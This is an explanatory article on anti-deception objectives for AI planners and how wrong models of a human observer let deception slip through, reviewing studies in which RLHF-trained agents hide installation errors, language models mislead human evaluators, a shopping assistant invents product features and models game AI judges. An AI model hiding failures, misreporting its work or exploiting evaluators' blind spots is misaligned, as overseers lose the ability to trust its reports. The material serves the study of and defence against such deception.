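# Preventing AI deception when the model of the human observer is wrong

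## What an anti-deception objective assumes about the observer

An anti-deception objective is a rule, built into an artificial agent's goal, that forbids the agent from creating false beliefs in someone who watches or listens to it. The agent might be a coding assistant that reports on its work, or a robot whose movements let people in the room infer where it is heading. The agent is the planner, because it chooses the actions or messages, and the person who forms beliefs from them is the observer.

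An anti-deception objective is hard to follow because the planner cannot see the observer's beliefs. Before acting, it has to predict what she will come to believe, using only an observer model that represents her prior beliefs, what she can see and how she interprets it. The planner therefore checks its actions against this model rather than her actual beliefs.

### Why the rule concerns beliefs and not sentences

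*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why a rule against false statements falls short, although such a rule would be easier to enforce because one can check a sentence against the facts without considering who hears it. First, a speaker can rarely tell the whole truth, so some omission is inevitable. Second, true statements can leave a misleading impression. Third, a false statement can bring a listener closer to the truth if her beliefs are far enough off. For example, someone who expects a ten-minute commute learns something from being told it takes an hour, even if it really takes fifty minutes. Fourth, a statement further from the truth may lead the listener to act more in line with her own goals, as when a hiker turns back in time because she was told the storm would arrive earlier than it really will.

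A true message can mislead. For example, a planner might write a program that does not work and give the observer a log of the test run. The planner can leave the error messages in the log or send them somewhere else. Without them, the log contains no false sentences, but a reader may still conclude that the program works.

Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by what the conversation does to the listener. In their example, a seller describes a house to a buyer, who must decide whether to sign up for a viewing. The buyer starts with some belief about the house, revises it after hearing the message, using her own (possibly mistaken) idea of how the seller talks, and then takes whichever action looks best to her. Her regret is the reward she would have got by acting on her original belief, minus the reward she gets after listening. The seller has deceived her if the regret is positive,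 meaning she would have done better without the conversation. (Their printed equation subtracts in the other order, but the text is clear that positive regret means deception.)

"Reward" in this definition can mean either how well the listener's task turns out or how accurate her beliefs are. To see which is closer to ordinary intuition, Abdulhai and colleagues had 50 people rate the deceptiveness of short exchanges about a house sale, a nutrition consultation and small talk between colleagues. Regret about beliefs correlated with the ratings more strongly than regret about the task did, at 0.67 against 0.34 for the house sale, 0.25 against 0.17 for the nutrition consultation, and 0.37 against 0.26 for the small talk. A regression combining both did better still, as a fitted combination usually does. The evidence favours defining deception through beliefs, though the correlation for the nutrition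 exchanges is weak. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that people rating those exchanges were unsure how the listener would take what she heard.

In a later paper from the same group, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that the regret measure, as implemented there, records how much a listener's beliefs move but not whether they move towards the truth. A rule built on this idea must penalise only movement towards something false, because penalising all movement would penalise informing people. Unlike the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), the rule need not consider whether the planner intended the effect.

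### The clean log in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the usual account of how a person should revise a belief. She starts with a prior, the probability she gives a hypothesis before the evidence arrives. She has likelihoods, which are the probabilities she would have given to this evidence if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. From these she gets her posterior, the probability after the evidence:

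$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{works})\,P(\text{works})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{works})\,P(\text{works})+P(\text{clean}\mid\text{broken})\,P(\text{broken})}$$

Suppose the observer's prior that the program works is 0.5. She expects a clean log with probability 0.9 if the program works (a working program sometimes prints a harmless warning) and with probability $q$ if it is broken. After a clean log, her belief that the program works is $0.9/(0.9+q)$, since the equal priors cancel.

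The number $q$ is the probability she assigns to a broken program producing a spotless log. Two observers with different values of $q$ can read the same log from the same broken program and reach different beliefs. An observer who has often seen broken programs produce spotless logs might have $q=0.8$, and her belief that the program works rises only from 0.5 to $0.9/1.7$, about 0.53. An observer who assumes that faults show up in logs might have $q=0.1$, and her belief rises to $0.9/1.0=0.90$.

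By the same arithmetic, a log that includes the error message lowers the first observer's belief to 0.33 and the second's to 0.10.

### The objective

The rule now takes the form of a constrained maximisation. The planner looks for a policy $\pi$, a way of choosing its actions, that earns as much task reward $R$ as possible while no action raises the observer's belief in anything false by more than a fixed amount $\delta$, the false-belief limit:

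$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_M(\varphi\mid a_t)-b_M(\varphi)\le\delta\;\text{ for every false }\varphi$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ the action at time $t$. The symbol $b_M(\varphi)$ is the observer's belief in the statement $\varphi$ before the action, and $b_M(\varphi\mid a_t)$ her belief after it. The subscript $M$ is where the observer model enters. Both quantities are the model's predictions, and the real observer's belief appears nowhere in the formula. (The planner must also know which statements are false. A planner that is itself mistaken about the program will pass on its mistake with a clear record.)

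With $\delta=0.05$, the clean log is allowed if $M$ contains $q=0.8$, because the predicted rise is 0.03. If $M$ contains $q=0.1$, the predicted rise is 0.40 and the planner must show the errors. The planner usually gets more reward for the clean log, since people pay for or approve programs they think work, so the constraint conflicts with the reward.

Another way to write beliefs into an objective is to put them in the reward, as Ornik and Topcu (2018) do in *Deception in Optimal Control* for an agent that deceives on purpose. In their running example, robbers head for one of several banks while the police try to guess which, and reaching the bank is worth 10 if the police have guessed wrong and −10 if they have guessed right. They call a reward that depends on someone else's beliefs a belief-induced reward, and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) still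 uses it. A designer who wants honesty can instead subtract a penalty that grows with the observer's belief in the falsehood. A large enough task reward can outweigh this penalty for any amount of deception, whereas the limit rules out deception beyond $\delta$ however large the reward is.

The limit applies to each action separately, so nine messages that each strengthen a false belief by 0.05 can raise that belief from 0.5 to 0.95 without exceeding the limit. Measuring the rise from the start of the conversation prevents this. The limit also lets the planner leave the observer's existing false beliefs uncorrected, which some philosophers count as deception, as Abdulhai and colleagues note in their 2025 review of the definitions.

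### Acting on beliefs that the planner cannot see

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard decision-theory model of an agent that must act without seeing the true state of the world. The agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state. It keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward given that belief.

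Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, explain this with a game in which one door hides a prize and another hides a tiger. A player gains 10 for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 for listening. When she listens, the growl seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, she should open a door only if she is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. If she starts from even odds, one growl makes her 85% sure, so she should not open a door. Two growls from the same side make her 97% sure, which is enough.

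Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP adds a second agent whose mind is part of what stays hidden. The state consists of the physical world and a model of the other agent, which can include that agent's beliefs, preferences and way of observing. They assume that one agent can never directly observe or change another's model. The second assumption rules out what they call "mind control", because an agent's beliefs change only when it observes something and updates.

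The second assumption helps an anti-deception objective because it leaves only one way to influence the observer's beliefs. The planner has to work out what she will see and what she will conclude from it. The first assumption causes the trouble. Abdulhai and colleagues, who model their speaker as a POMDP, also include the listener's belief and the listener's model of the speaker's behavior in the hidden state, and they note that the speaker may know neither.

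### What goes into an observer model

The clean-log example uses only three numbers, but each represents something a planner could get wrong in a different way. Four parts of the observer model are worth distinguishing.

The prior is what the observer believes before the planner acts. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, design vehicles that hide their destination from onlookers, which requires an observer model as much as honest planning does. They note that researchers typically give the onlooker a uniform prior over destinations when vehicle and onlooker meet only once, and can estimate the prior from past data when they meet repeatedly. In the clean-log example, an observer with $q=0.1$ who already thinks the program probably works moves only from 0.90 to 0.99, a rise of 0.09, compared with 0.40 for the undecided observer.

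The objective also assumes something about what the observer sees. She reads the log and does not watch the program run. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), which deals with robots that try to make their goals easy to recognise, drops the usual assumption that planner and observer share one observation model. It introduces a function that translates the planning problem into the observer's perspective, so the robot can estimate how its behaviour looks to the observer.

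Two observers can see the same log and interpret it differently. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies a case similar to the clean-log case, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. An agent has to install graphics software called CUDA, and it can suppress the error messages. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, a human evaluator assigns probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ to the agent having tried, failed and hidden the failure, and the remaining probability to its never having tried. If $p_{\text{hide}}$ is small enough, training on her judgements teaches the agent to hide errors, so what the agent learns depends on a belief that the log does not reveal. In the paper's experiments, the agent switched from hiding errors to installing with ordinary logging at exactly the value of $p_{\text{hide}}$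 that the theory predicts.

Lang and colleagues allow the evaluator's belief to be any probability distribution over what might have happened. Others assume a specific formula for the observer's beliefs. Savas and colleagues assume that the observer expects a vehicle to take efficient routes to its goal, and a parameter $\alpha$ sets how much efficiency she expects. When $\alpha$ is near zero, she expects the most efficient route and treats every detour as a clue to the destination. As $\alpha$ grows without bound, she expects random movement, so the route doesn't change her beliefs about the destination and can't mislead her. Savas and colleagues also assume that the planner knows $\alpha$ and how efficient each route is. Such formulas are approximations, and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* describes its own version as a proxy for the observer's beliefs.

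The last part is the observer's depth of reasoning, meaning how many layers deep she thinks about what the planner thinks about her. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define this depth in levels. A level-0 agent treats all other agents as noise in the environment, a level-1 agent models the others as level-0 agents, and so on. An agent at any level can fail to predict one that reasons more deeply. With $M$ candidate models at each level, planning at level $l$ means solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, so any real planner has to limit its depth.

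In the clean-log example, the observer's depth of reasoning about the planner matters only through its effect on $q$. An observer who gives no thought to the planner reads the log as she would a thermometer. She expects broken programs to throw errors, so her $q$ is low. An observer one layer deeper asks which log the planner would like her to see and concludes that it would tidy up a bad one. Her $q$ is near 0.9, and at that value a clean log does not change her belief. The "naïve" listener that Abdulhai and colleagues adopt in their 2025 paper reasons like the first observer. She takes any stated fact to be true with probability $1-\epsilon$. If she treats a clean log as the statement "the program works", then $\epsilon=0.1$ gives exactly the $q=0.1$ of the example.

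*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) measures how much the victim of a bluff loses by reasoning too shallowly. It compares her decision with the one she would have made if she had reasoned two levels deeper, which is enough to see through the bluff.

### What the planner may not know

Ornik and Topcu distinguish three things a planner may not know about the observer: her current belief, the rule by which her belief changes, and what she does with that belief, and so how it affects the planner's reward. For the robbers, these are which bank the police currently suspect, how the police revise their suspicion as the car moves, and how much reward the robbers lose by arriving where the police are waiting.

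Not knowing what the observer thinks or how she thinks affects the constraint in the anti-deception objective, because the planner uses both to predict how much her belief will rise. Not knowing what she does with her belief affects only the reward. For example, a planner that misjudges how often people buy programs they trust will earn less reward than it could, but it will predict their beliefs just as well.

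A second distinction, independent of the first, matters more for whether the limit holds. A planner may face an unobserved belief, an uncertain parameter, or a misspecified model.

When the observer's belief is unobserved, the planner knows how she updates but not what she currently believes. Ornik and Topcu give the planner a probability distribution over her possible starting beliefs and update that distribution with the known rule. They warn that the resulting plan may do badly if the starting distribution is wrong. Not knowing her prior is sometimes harmless. For example, if the planner knows that $q=0.8$, it does not need her prior, because a clean log cannot raise her belief by more than 0.03 whatever that prior is.

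With an uncertain parameter, the planner knows the correct form of the observer's rule but not one number in it. The observer's belief after a clean log will be $0.9/(0.9+q)$, where $q$ is either 0.1 or 0.8. If the planner gives the two values equal weight, it predicts an average rise in belief of about 0.21 and shows the errors. It could also plan for the worst rule in the set, as Ornik and Topcu do. Either way, the true value is among the candidates, so watching how observers react can narrow them down.

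A model is misspecified if no setting of its free parameters makes it right. Suppose the observer skims. A clean one-page log takes her belief to 0.90, but a clean forty-page log leaves it at 0.53 because she wonders what is buried in it. A planner whose model has a single $q$ for all logs cannot represent both reactions. If it fits $q$ to her reactions to a hundred logs of both lengths, it will get a value in between, and further data will make it more confident in a value that is wrong for both lengths.

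Lang and colleagues found that standard RLHF, a widely used method, misspecifies the human observer. It assumes that the evaluator sees everything the system did and prefers the better of two runs with a reliability set by a parameter $\beta$. If two runs leave identical logs but one had a hidden failure, a real evaluator who reads only the logs has no reason to prefer either. Yet the standard model predicts that she is more likely to prefer the run that went better, for every $\beta$ above zero.

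## False beliefs that a wrong model fails to register

Suppose the planner in the clean-log example assumes $q=0.8$. It predicts that the log will raise the observer's belief that the broken program works by 0.03, which is within the limit of 0.05, so it sends the log and records the message as harmless. If the real observer has $q=0.1$, her belief rises by 0.40, eight times the limit. This is undetected deception, because the planner's action produces a false belief that its observer model does not register.

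If the two values are swapped, the planner assumes $q=0.1$, predicts a rise of 0.40 and withholds the clean log, although the log would have moved the real observer's belief by only 0.03. This mistaken ban does her no harm, because she gets the error messages instead and ends up closer to the truth. A mistaken ban does more harm when the forbidden message is useful, for instance when the planner wrongly expects a short summary to mislead her and sends forty pages instead.

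A mistaken ban is also easier for a designer to spot than undetected deception. The ban lowers the planner's reward, so it shows up as poor performance. Undetected deception raises the reward, and a designer can find it only by asking the observer what she believes or running the program.

Errors of the same size in the assumed value of $q$ can do different amounts of harm. With $\delta=0.05$, the planner sends the clean log whenever it assumes that $q$ is above about 0.74. If it assumes 0.3 for an observer whose $q$ is 0.1, it still shows her the errors in the log. If it assumes 0.8 for an observer whose $q$ is 0.6, it sends the clean log and her belief rises by 0.10, twice the limit.

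### Why searching for a better action makes this worse

A planner usually has many ways to act. A coding assistant, for example, can choose how to word its report, which tests to run and how much of the log to include. Its observer model will overstate the effect of some of these choices on the observer's belief and understate the effect of others. The planner selects the action that earns the most within the limit on deception. Because people pay more for programs they trust, the actions that earn the most tend to be misleading, and the only misleading actions within the limit are those whose effect the model understates.

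An illustrative calculation, which comes from no published source, gives a sense of the scale. Suppose every candidate action really raises the observer's false belief by 0.30, and the limit is 0.05. The model's prediction for each candidate is the true rise plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.10. A candidate passes if its error is −0.25 or lower, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The probability of that is 0.6%. With $n$ candidates, the probability that at least one passes is

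$$1-(1-0.0062)^n$$

This gives 6% for 10 candidates, 46% for 100 and 99.8% for 1,000.

This result depends mostly on the errors being independent. If one wrong value of $q$ caused all the errors, the candidates would pass or fail together, and the probability would stay at 0.6% for any number of them. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the probability for 1,000 candidates would be about 39%. The calculation also assumes that the planner chooses a misleading action that passes instead of an honest one, which is reasonable only if the misleading one has a higher reward.

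Under the same assumptions, the planner mistakenly bans an action with no effect on the observer's belief 31% of the time. But the probability that it bans all of ten such actions is less than one in 100,000, so a planner with many options can nearly always find a harmless one that it allows. Searching over more actions therefore reduces the harm from mistaken bans but makes undetected deception likely.

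This is a version of the optimiser's curse, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits to Smith and Winkler (2006). Choosing the option with the best estimated value leads to disappointment on average, because it favours options whose estimates are too high. A pass mark adds to the bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which covers AI systems that test and adopt changes to themselves, considers a change that does harm of size $e$, measured with noise of standard deviation $e$. The noise averages zero over all such changes, but it averages about $1.53e$ in the change's favour among those that look good enough to adopt. The same formula applied to the planner gives an average error of 0.28 among the actions that pass. The planner's records would therefore show a typical predicted rise of 0.02 for actions that actually raise the false belief by 0.30.

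Those results concern noisy estimates, which more data can improve. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that misspecification can cause the same problem without noise. In its example, a model is used to choose the best of a range of treatments. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the past data come from randomly assigned treatments, and separate data are used for choosing and for evaluating. The chosen treatment's estimated result is still comparable to the best that any treatment could achieve, but its real result is zero, because the choice leads to the region where the model is worst. Similarly, an observer model could predict a person's reactions to ordinary logs very well and still fail on the log the planner picks.

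### Training that assumes the human sees everything

The calculation above treats the model's errors as random. Lang and colleagues study an extreme and systematic error, the assumption in standard RLHF that the evaluator sees everything. An anti-deception objective that used this observer model would forbid nothing, because someone who sees everything ends up with no false beliefs. The predicted increase in any false belief would therefore never be above zero, whatever the planner hides.

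RLHF contains no false-belief limit in any case, so the question is what the agent learns. Lang and colleagues write $\vec s$ for the full sequence of states in a run and $G(\vec s)$ for its return, the total reward the run really earned. The human evaluator sees only $\vec O(\vec s)$, such as a log. Her beliefs form a matrix $\mathbf B$ with a row for everything she might see and a column for everything that might have happened. The entry $B(\vec s'\mid\vec o)$ is the probability she gives to $\vec s'$ after seeing $\vec o$. Averaging the returns with these probabilities gives the observation return, which is how good a run looks to her:

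$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B\big(\vec s'\mid\vec O(\vec s)\big)\,G(\vec s')$$

When the human observer compares two runs, she tends to prefer the one that looks better. The training algorithm treats her choices as evidence about the true return $G$. With unlimited comparisons it recovers, up to a constant, the return $G_{\text{obs}}$ that each run appears to her to have. It then trains the agent to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, when it should maximise $J$, the average of $G$.

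$J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ would be equal if the evaluator reasoned perfectly by Bayes' rule and knew exactly which policy had produced the run. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it shows the problem, which is that her beliefs don't keep up with the agent's behaviour as training changes it.

Two kinds of misjudgement can follow. The overestimation error $E^+$ of a run is the amount by which it looks better than it was, and zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it looks worse than it was. Writing $\overline{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\overline{E}^-(\pi)$ for their averages under a policy $\pi$, Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy:

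- Deceptive inflation: $\overline{E}^+$ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is $J_{\text{obs}}$. The agent looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
- Overjustification: $\overline{E}^-$ is lower than under the reference policy, and so is $J$. The agent corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work, but does worse work overall. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what comes next.

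Their theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that is best by the true measure $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be one that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$. The reason is an identity that follows from the definitions:

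$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\overline{E}^+(\pi)-\overline{E}^-(\pi)$$

Going from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $\overline{E}^+-\overline{E}^-$ must rise. Either $\overline{E}^+$ rises, which is deceptive inflation when combined with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, or $\overline{E}^-$ falls, which is overjustification when combined with the lower $J$. The theorem sets no minimum size for either failure, so a policy that inflates its apparent return by a trivial amount still counts.

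### How suspicious the evaluator has to be

The software-installation example shows how large the effect can be. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, which is worth 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. A hidden failure is worth $-5-r$, where $r$ is how much the evaluator minds the concealment. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, her suspicion is again $p_{\text{hide}}$.

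A visible failure costs the agent 5 in her eyes, and a hidden one costs it $p_{\text{hide}}(5+r)$ on average. The agent therefore learns to hide failures when

$$p_{\text{hide}}<\frac{5}{5+r}$$

If $r=1$, the agent stops hiding failures only if she is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. If $r=5$, she has to be more than 50% sure. The condition does not depend on the chance that the installation succeeds.

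With $r=1$, $p_{\text{hide}}=0.5$ and a 50% chance of success, installing with ordinary logging earns an average return of 3.5, and installing with errors suppressed earns 3.0. The second policy appears to the evaluator to earn 4.5, so RLHF selects it. Its overestimation error is $4.5-3.0=1.5$.

A more suspicious evaluator stops the agent from hiding errors but can cause the other failure, overjustification. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. The log then has no message about CUDA. An evaluator with $p_{\text{hide}}=0.9$ suspects a hidden failure and values the run at −4.4. An agent trained on her judgements attempts the installation with ordinary logging, for an average return of −2.5, because she rates even a visible failure above silence. Overjustification resembles a mistaken ban in that the agent gives up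 a harmless action because someone would misread it. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy.

In a second example, silence has the opposite meaning. The agent installs the programming language Python and can also install NumPy, a package whose installer prints a message only when it fails. If the evaluator is 90% confident that silence means a successful installation, and the installation has an even chance of succeeding, the agent learns to skip NumPy and still get credit for installing it. If she is only 10% confident, the agent learns to print a long log that she would prefer not to read.

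These are toy problems with seven or fewer states. Lang and colleagues did not collect judgements from people but computed them from their formula for a synthetic human, using 28 pairs of runs. They also assume that she holds beliefs about the entire run, whereas they expect real people to form beliefs only about a few features of it. The assumption that observations depend only on the state of the world means that the agent can suppress a log entry but cannot write a false one. A language model that reports on its own work can do both, so the examples may understate the problem. (Whether a correct or nearly correct $\mathbf B$ would repair the training is a question about how accurate the observer model has to be.)

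### Evaluators misled by trained models

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an early case in which real evaluators misread an AI's behaviour. They watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes believed it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such mistakes more common. People judged the output of language models before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, and they could read both the passage and the model's argument. In the other, 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge a program, which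 they could run and test. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and paid more for correct judgements.

They trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using a reward model that imitated human judgements of this task and the other using a reward model that learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple tests people wrote in a pilot study.

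| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the models were trained. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

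The programming results closely match the clean-log example, with a passed test in place of a clean log. Wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. In one case, the trained program did so while passing only 27% of the full test set, compared with 58% for the untrained program. Training raised the probability that a broken program would pass an evaluator's tests, so an evaluator who had learned her $q$ from ordinary broken programs would be using a value that was too low.

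How far this result generalises is in dispute. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll inspected the code and reran part of the experiment for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They found that the question-answering reward models never received the passage, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The model in training saw too little of the passage to answer 86–88% of the questions. When they used a newer model that could read longer texts and supplied the full text, accuracy under the general reward rose from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared.

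They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text. But in their own control run, which cut the text again and used the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the older model or the different prompts must also have mattered. They did not repeat the human study.

In a reply included in the critique's LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argue that cutting inputs is common practice and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. On that account, the reward model is a partial observer of the kind Lang and colleagues describe. The experiment then supports the claim that training on uninformed judgements misleads people, but gives little evidence of how often well-run training does so. The programming result is more robust. Its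 training also cut off about a third of the prompts, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

Newer experiments have mostly trained against simulated evaluators, which allows more control but doesn't show how people would react. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products when the simulated customer could not. When the evaluator rated the assistant straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the customer's choices fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. When the evaluator saw the simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, real value rose instead. Only the timing of the rating had changed, so the training had probably exploited the false belief held at the time of the immediate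 rating. The paper also reports that the results of an online study with real users favoured the assistants trained on the later ratings.

A more capable evaluator helps only to a degree. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), models trained against the strongest AI judge eventually got 47–54% of their wrong answers accepted, compared with 76–99% for the other judges. Resistance to persuasion may make things worse. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for how far they shifted a receiver's belief. After 100 training steps, the rate of false information was 0.73 against a neutral receiver and nearly 1.0 against a stubborn one. In the installation example, a suspicious evaluator stops the agent from hiding failures, but the agent there cannot invent evidence.

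Measuring undetected deception is also hard because a misleading statement can be true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which people and language models tried to steer someone to a wrong answer. Judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, with a kappa of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The persuaders relied on misleading statements alone in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, but they were free to lie. A planner with a limit on false beliefs might use true but misleading statements instead if its observer model underrates their effect.

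## False beliefs that a wrong model causes

In the clean-log example, the misleading message also earned the planner more reward, and the planner could send it because its observer model was wrong. A wrong model can also cause the planner to mislead someone it is trying to inform. This unintended deception happens when the planner chooses a message that its model predicts will produce an accurate belief, but the observer reasons differently and forms a false one.

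### Overcorrection

Suppose a planner has to tell a warehouse worker how much a hoist can carry. The true limit is 100 kg, and the objective rewards the planner for leaving her with an accurate belief. Its observer model assumes that she expects exaggeration and takes 20% off any figure she hears, so the planner reports 125 kg to make her believe $0.8\times125=100$ kg. But the worker takes figures at face value, so she believes that the hoist can carry 125 kg and may hang 120 kg from it.

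Let $L$ be the true limit, $d_M$ the fraction of a reported figure that the model expects her to believe, and $d$ the fraction she really believes. The planner reports $L/d_M$, and her belief becomes

$$b=\frac{d}{d_M}\,L$$

A plain report of the true figure would leave her believing $dL$. With $d_M=0.8$, the plain report gets her closer to the truth than the corrected one whenever $d$ is above $8/9$, that is, whenever she discounts by less than about 11%. The correction helps only if her actual discount is more than half the 20% that the planner assumes.

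If she discounts what she is told at all, the plain report leaves her belief too low, and she makes an extra trip with the hoist. But the corrected report leaves her belief too high whenever she is more trusting than the model assumes, which could lead to an injury.

The planner's records would show no problem, since the predicted belief and the true limit are both 100 kg. An auditor who compared the message with the facts would find the error at once.

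Overcorrection can also hide the error in the observer model that caused it. If the worker finds out that the planner adds a quarter to its figures, she will start taking a fifth off, and the observer model becomes correct for her. A new colleague who reads the same report will still believe the inflated figure of 125.

### Which objectives invite overcorrection

An objective that sets a target for the observer's final belief directly encourages overcorrection, because the planner must send whichever message its model predicts will produce that belief, whether or not the message is true.

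With the wrong model, the false-belief limit gives the same result, even though it looks safer because it only forbids things. The planner predicts that a report of 125 kg will leave the worker with the true belief, so the false-belief limit allows it. It predicts that a report of 100 kg, the true figure, will strengthen her false belief that the weight limit is about 80 kg. If that increase exceeds $\delta$, the planner may not report the true figure. It can stay silent if the task allows it, but a planner that earns reward for answering will say 125.

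Adding a ban on false statements to either objective rules out the 125 kg report, whatever the observer model contains. But if the worker really does take a fifth off, the true figure leaves her believing 80 kg. A false statement can help the listener, as it did the hiker in the earlier example, but only if the speaker correctly predicts how the listener will respond; otherwise it misleads them.

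A planner that must respect both the ban and the false-belief limit can't say 125 kg, and can't say 100 kg without explanation. It needs another true message that its model predicts will work. It might explain that 100 kg is the certified limit with no safety margin taken off, or show the worker the maker's plate. This is a good outcome, because the explanation does little harm to a worker who would have believed the figure without it.

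The ban does not fully prevent overcorrection. A planner that expects the worker to discount its figures can mention that an identical hoist once held 125 kg in a test and leave out that the hoist had to be scrapped afterwards. Both rules allow this message if the model predicts it will raise her belief to 100.

### Suspicion of honest signals

In the hoist example, the planner expected a suspicious observer and met a trusting one. The opposite mistake can make an honest signal misleading.

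Consider a robot that is heading for room A, and an onlooker who thinks A and B equally likely. The planner assumes that she trusts the robot and expects it to step towards its real destination with probability 0.8. Under that assumption, one step towards A raises her belief in A from 0.5 to 0.8. The real onlooker thinks there is a 75% chance that the robot is feinting, in which case it would step towards its real destination with probability only 0.2. For her, the probability of this step is $0.25\times0.8+0.75\times0.2=0.35$ if the robot is going to A and 0.65 if it is going to B. Her belief in B therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.65, an increase of 0.15, which is three times the limit of 0.05. A clearer signal misleads her more. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, her belief in A falls to about 0.28.

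Some evidence on how people interpret an honest agent's behavior comes from researchers who were trying to build deceptive agents and used honest ones for comparison. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) wanted agents to hide which of several destinations they were heading for. They note that planning against an assumed observer is optimal only if the real observer makes inferences in the same way. They consider this unlikely, because the real observer may be naïve, fully alert to tricks or somewhere in between.

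Liu and colleagues compared an honest agent with three deceptive ones. The ambiguous agent chose moves that kept several destinations plausible for as long as possible, and two irrational agents gave some weight to moves that looked irrational for every destination. To measure deception, the researchers first used a naïve algorithm as the observer. It compares the path so far with the best path to each destination and assigns each destination a probability. The deception score is the probability of the most likely wrong destination minus the probability of the right one, averaged over the path. A score above zero means that, on average, the algorithm gave a wrong destination a higher probability than the right one. Over 50 maps, the honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguous agent −0.16, and the irrational agents −0.13 and −0.009.

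They then replaced the algorithm with 69 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They told the participants that the agent might try to hide its destination. They made 480 pictures, one for each combination of 40 maps, the four agents, and three stopping points at 25%, 50% and 75% of the path. Each map had three or five possible destinations. Each participant saw 38 randomly chosen pictures and estimated how likely each destination was. The task took 11.5 minutes on average and paid $4.

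People were less accurate overall than the algorithm, even when the agent was honest. After a quarter of the path, their accuracy was close to chance. The honest agent was never deceptive according to the algorithm's estimates, but it was deceptive on average early in the path according to the participants' estimates. Liu and colleagues suggest that people mistook honest movement towards a destination for a feint. The deceptive agents also misled people for longer than the algorithm predicted. Their scores based on participants' estimates were still above zero at 75% of the path, when the algorithm's scores for all of them were below zero on average.

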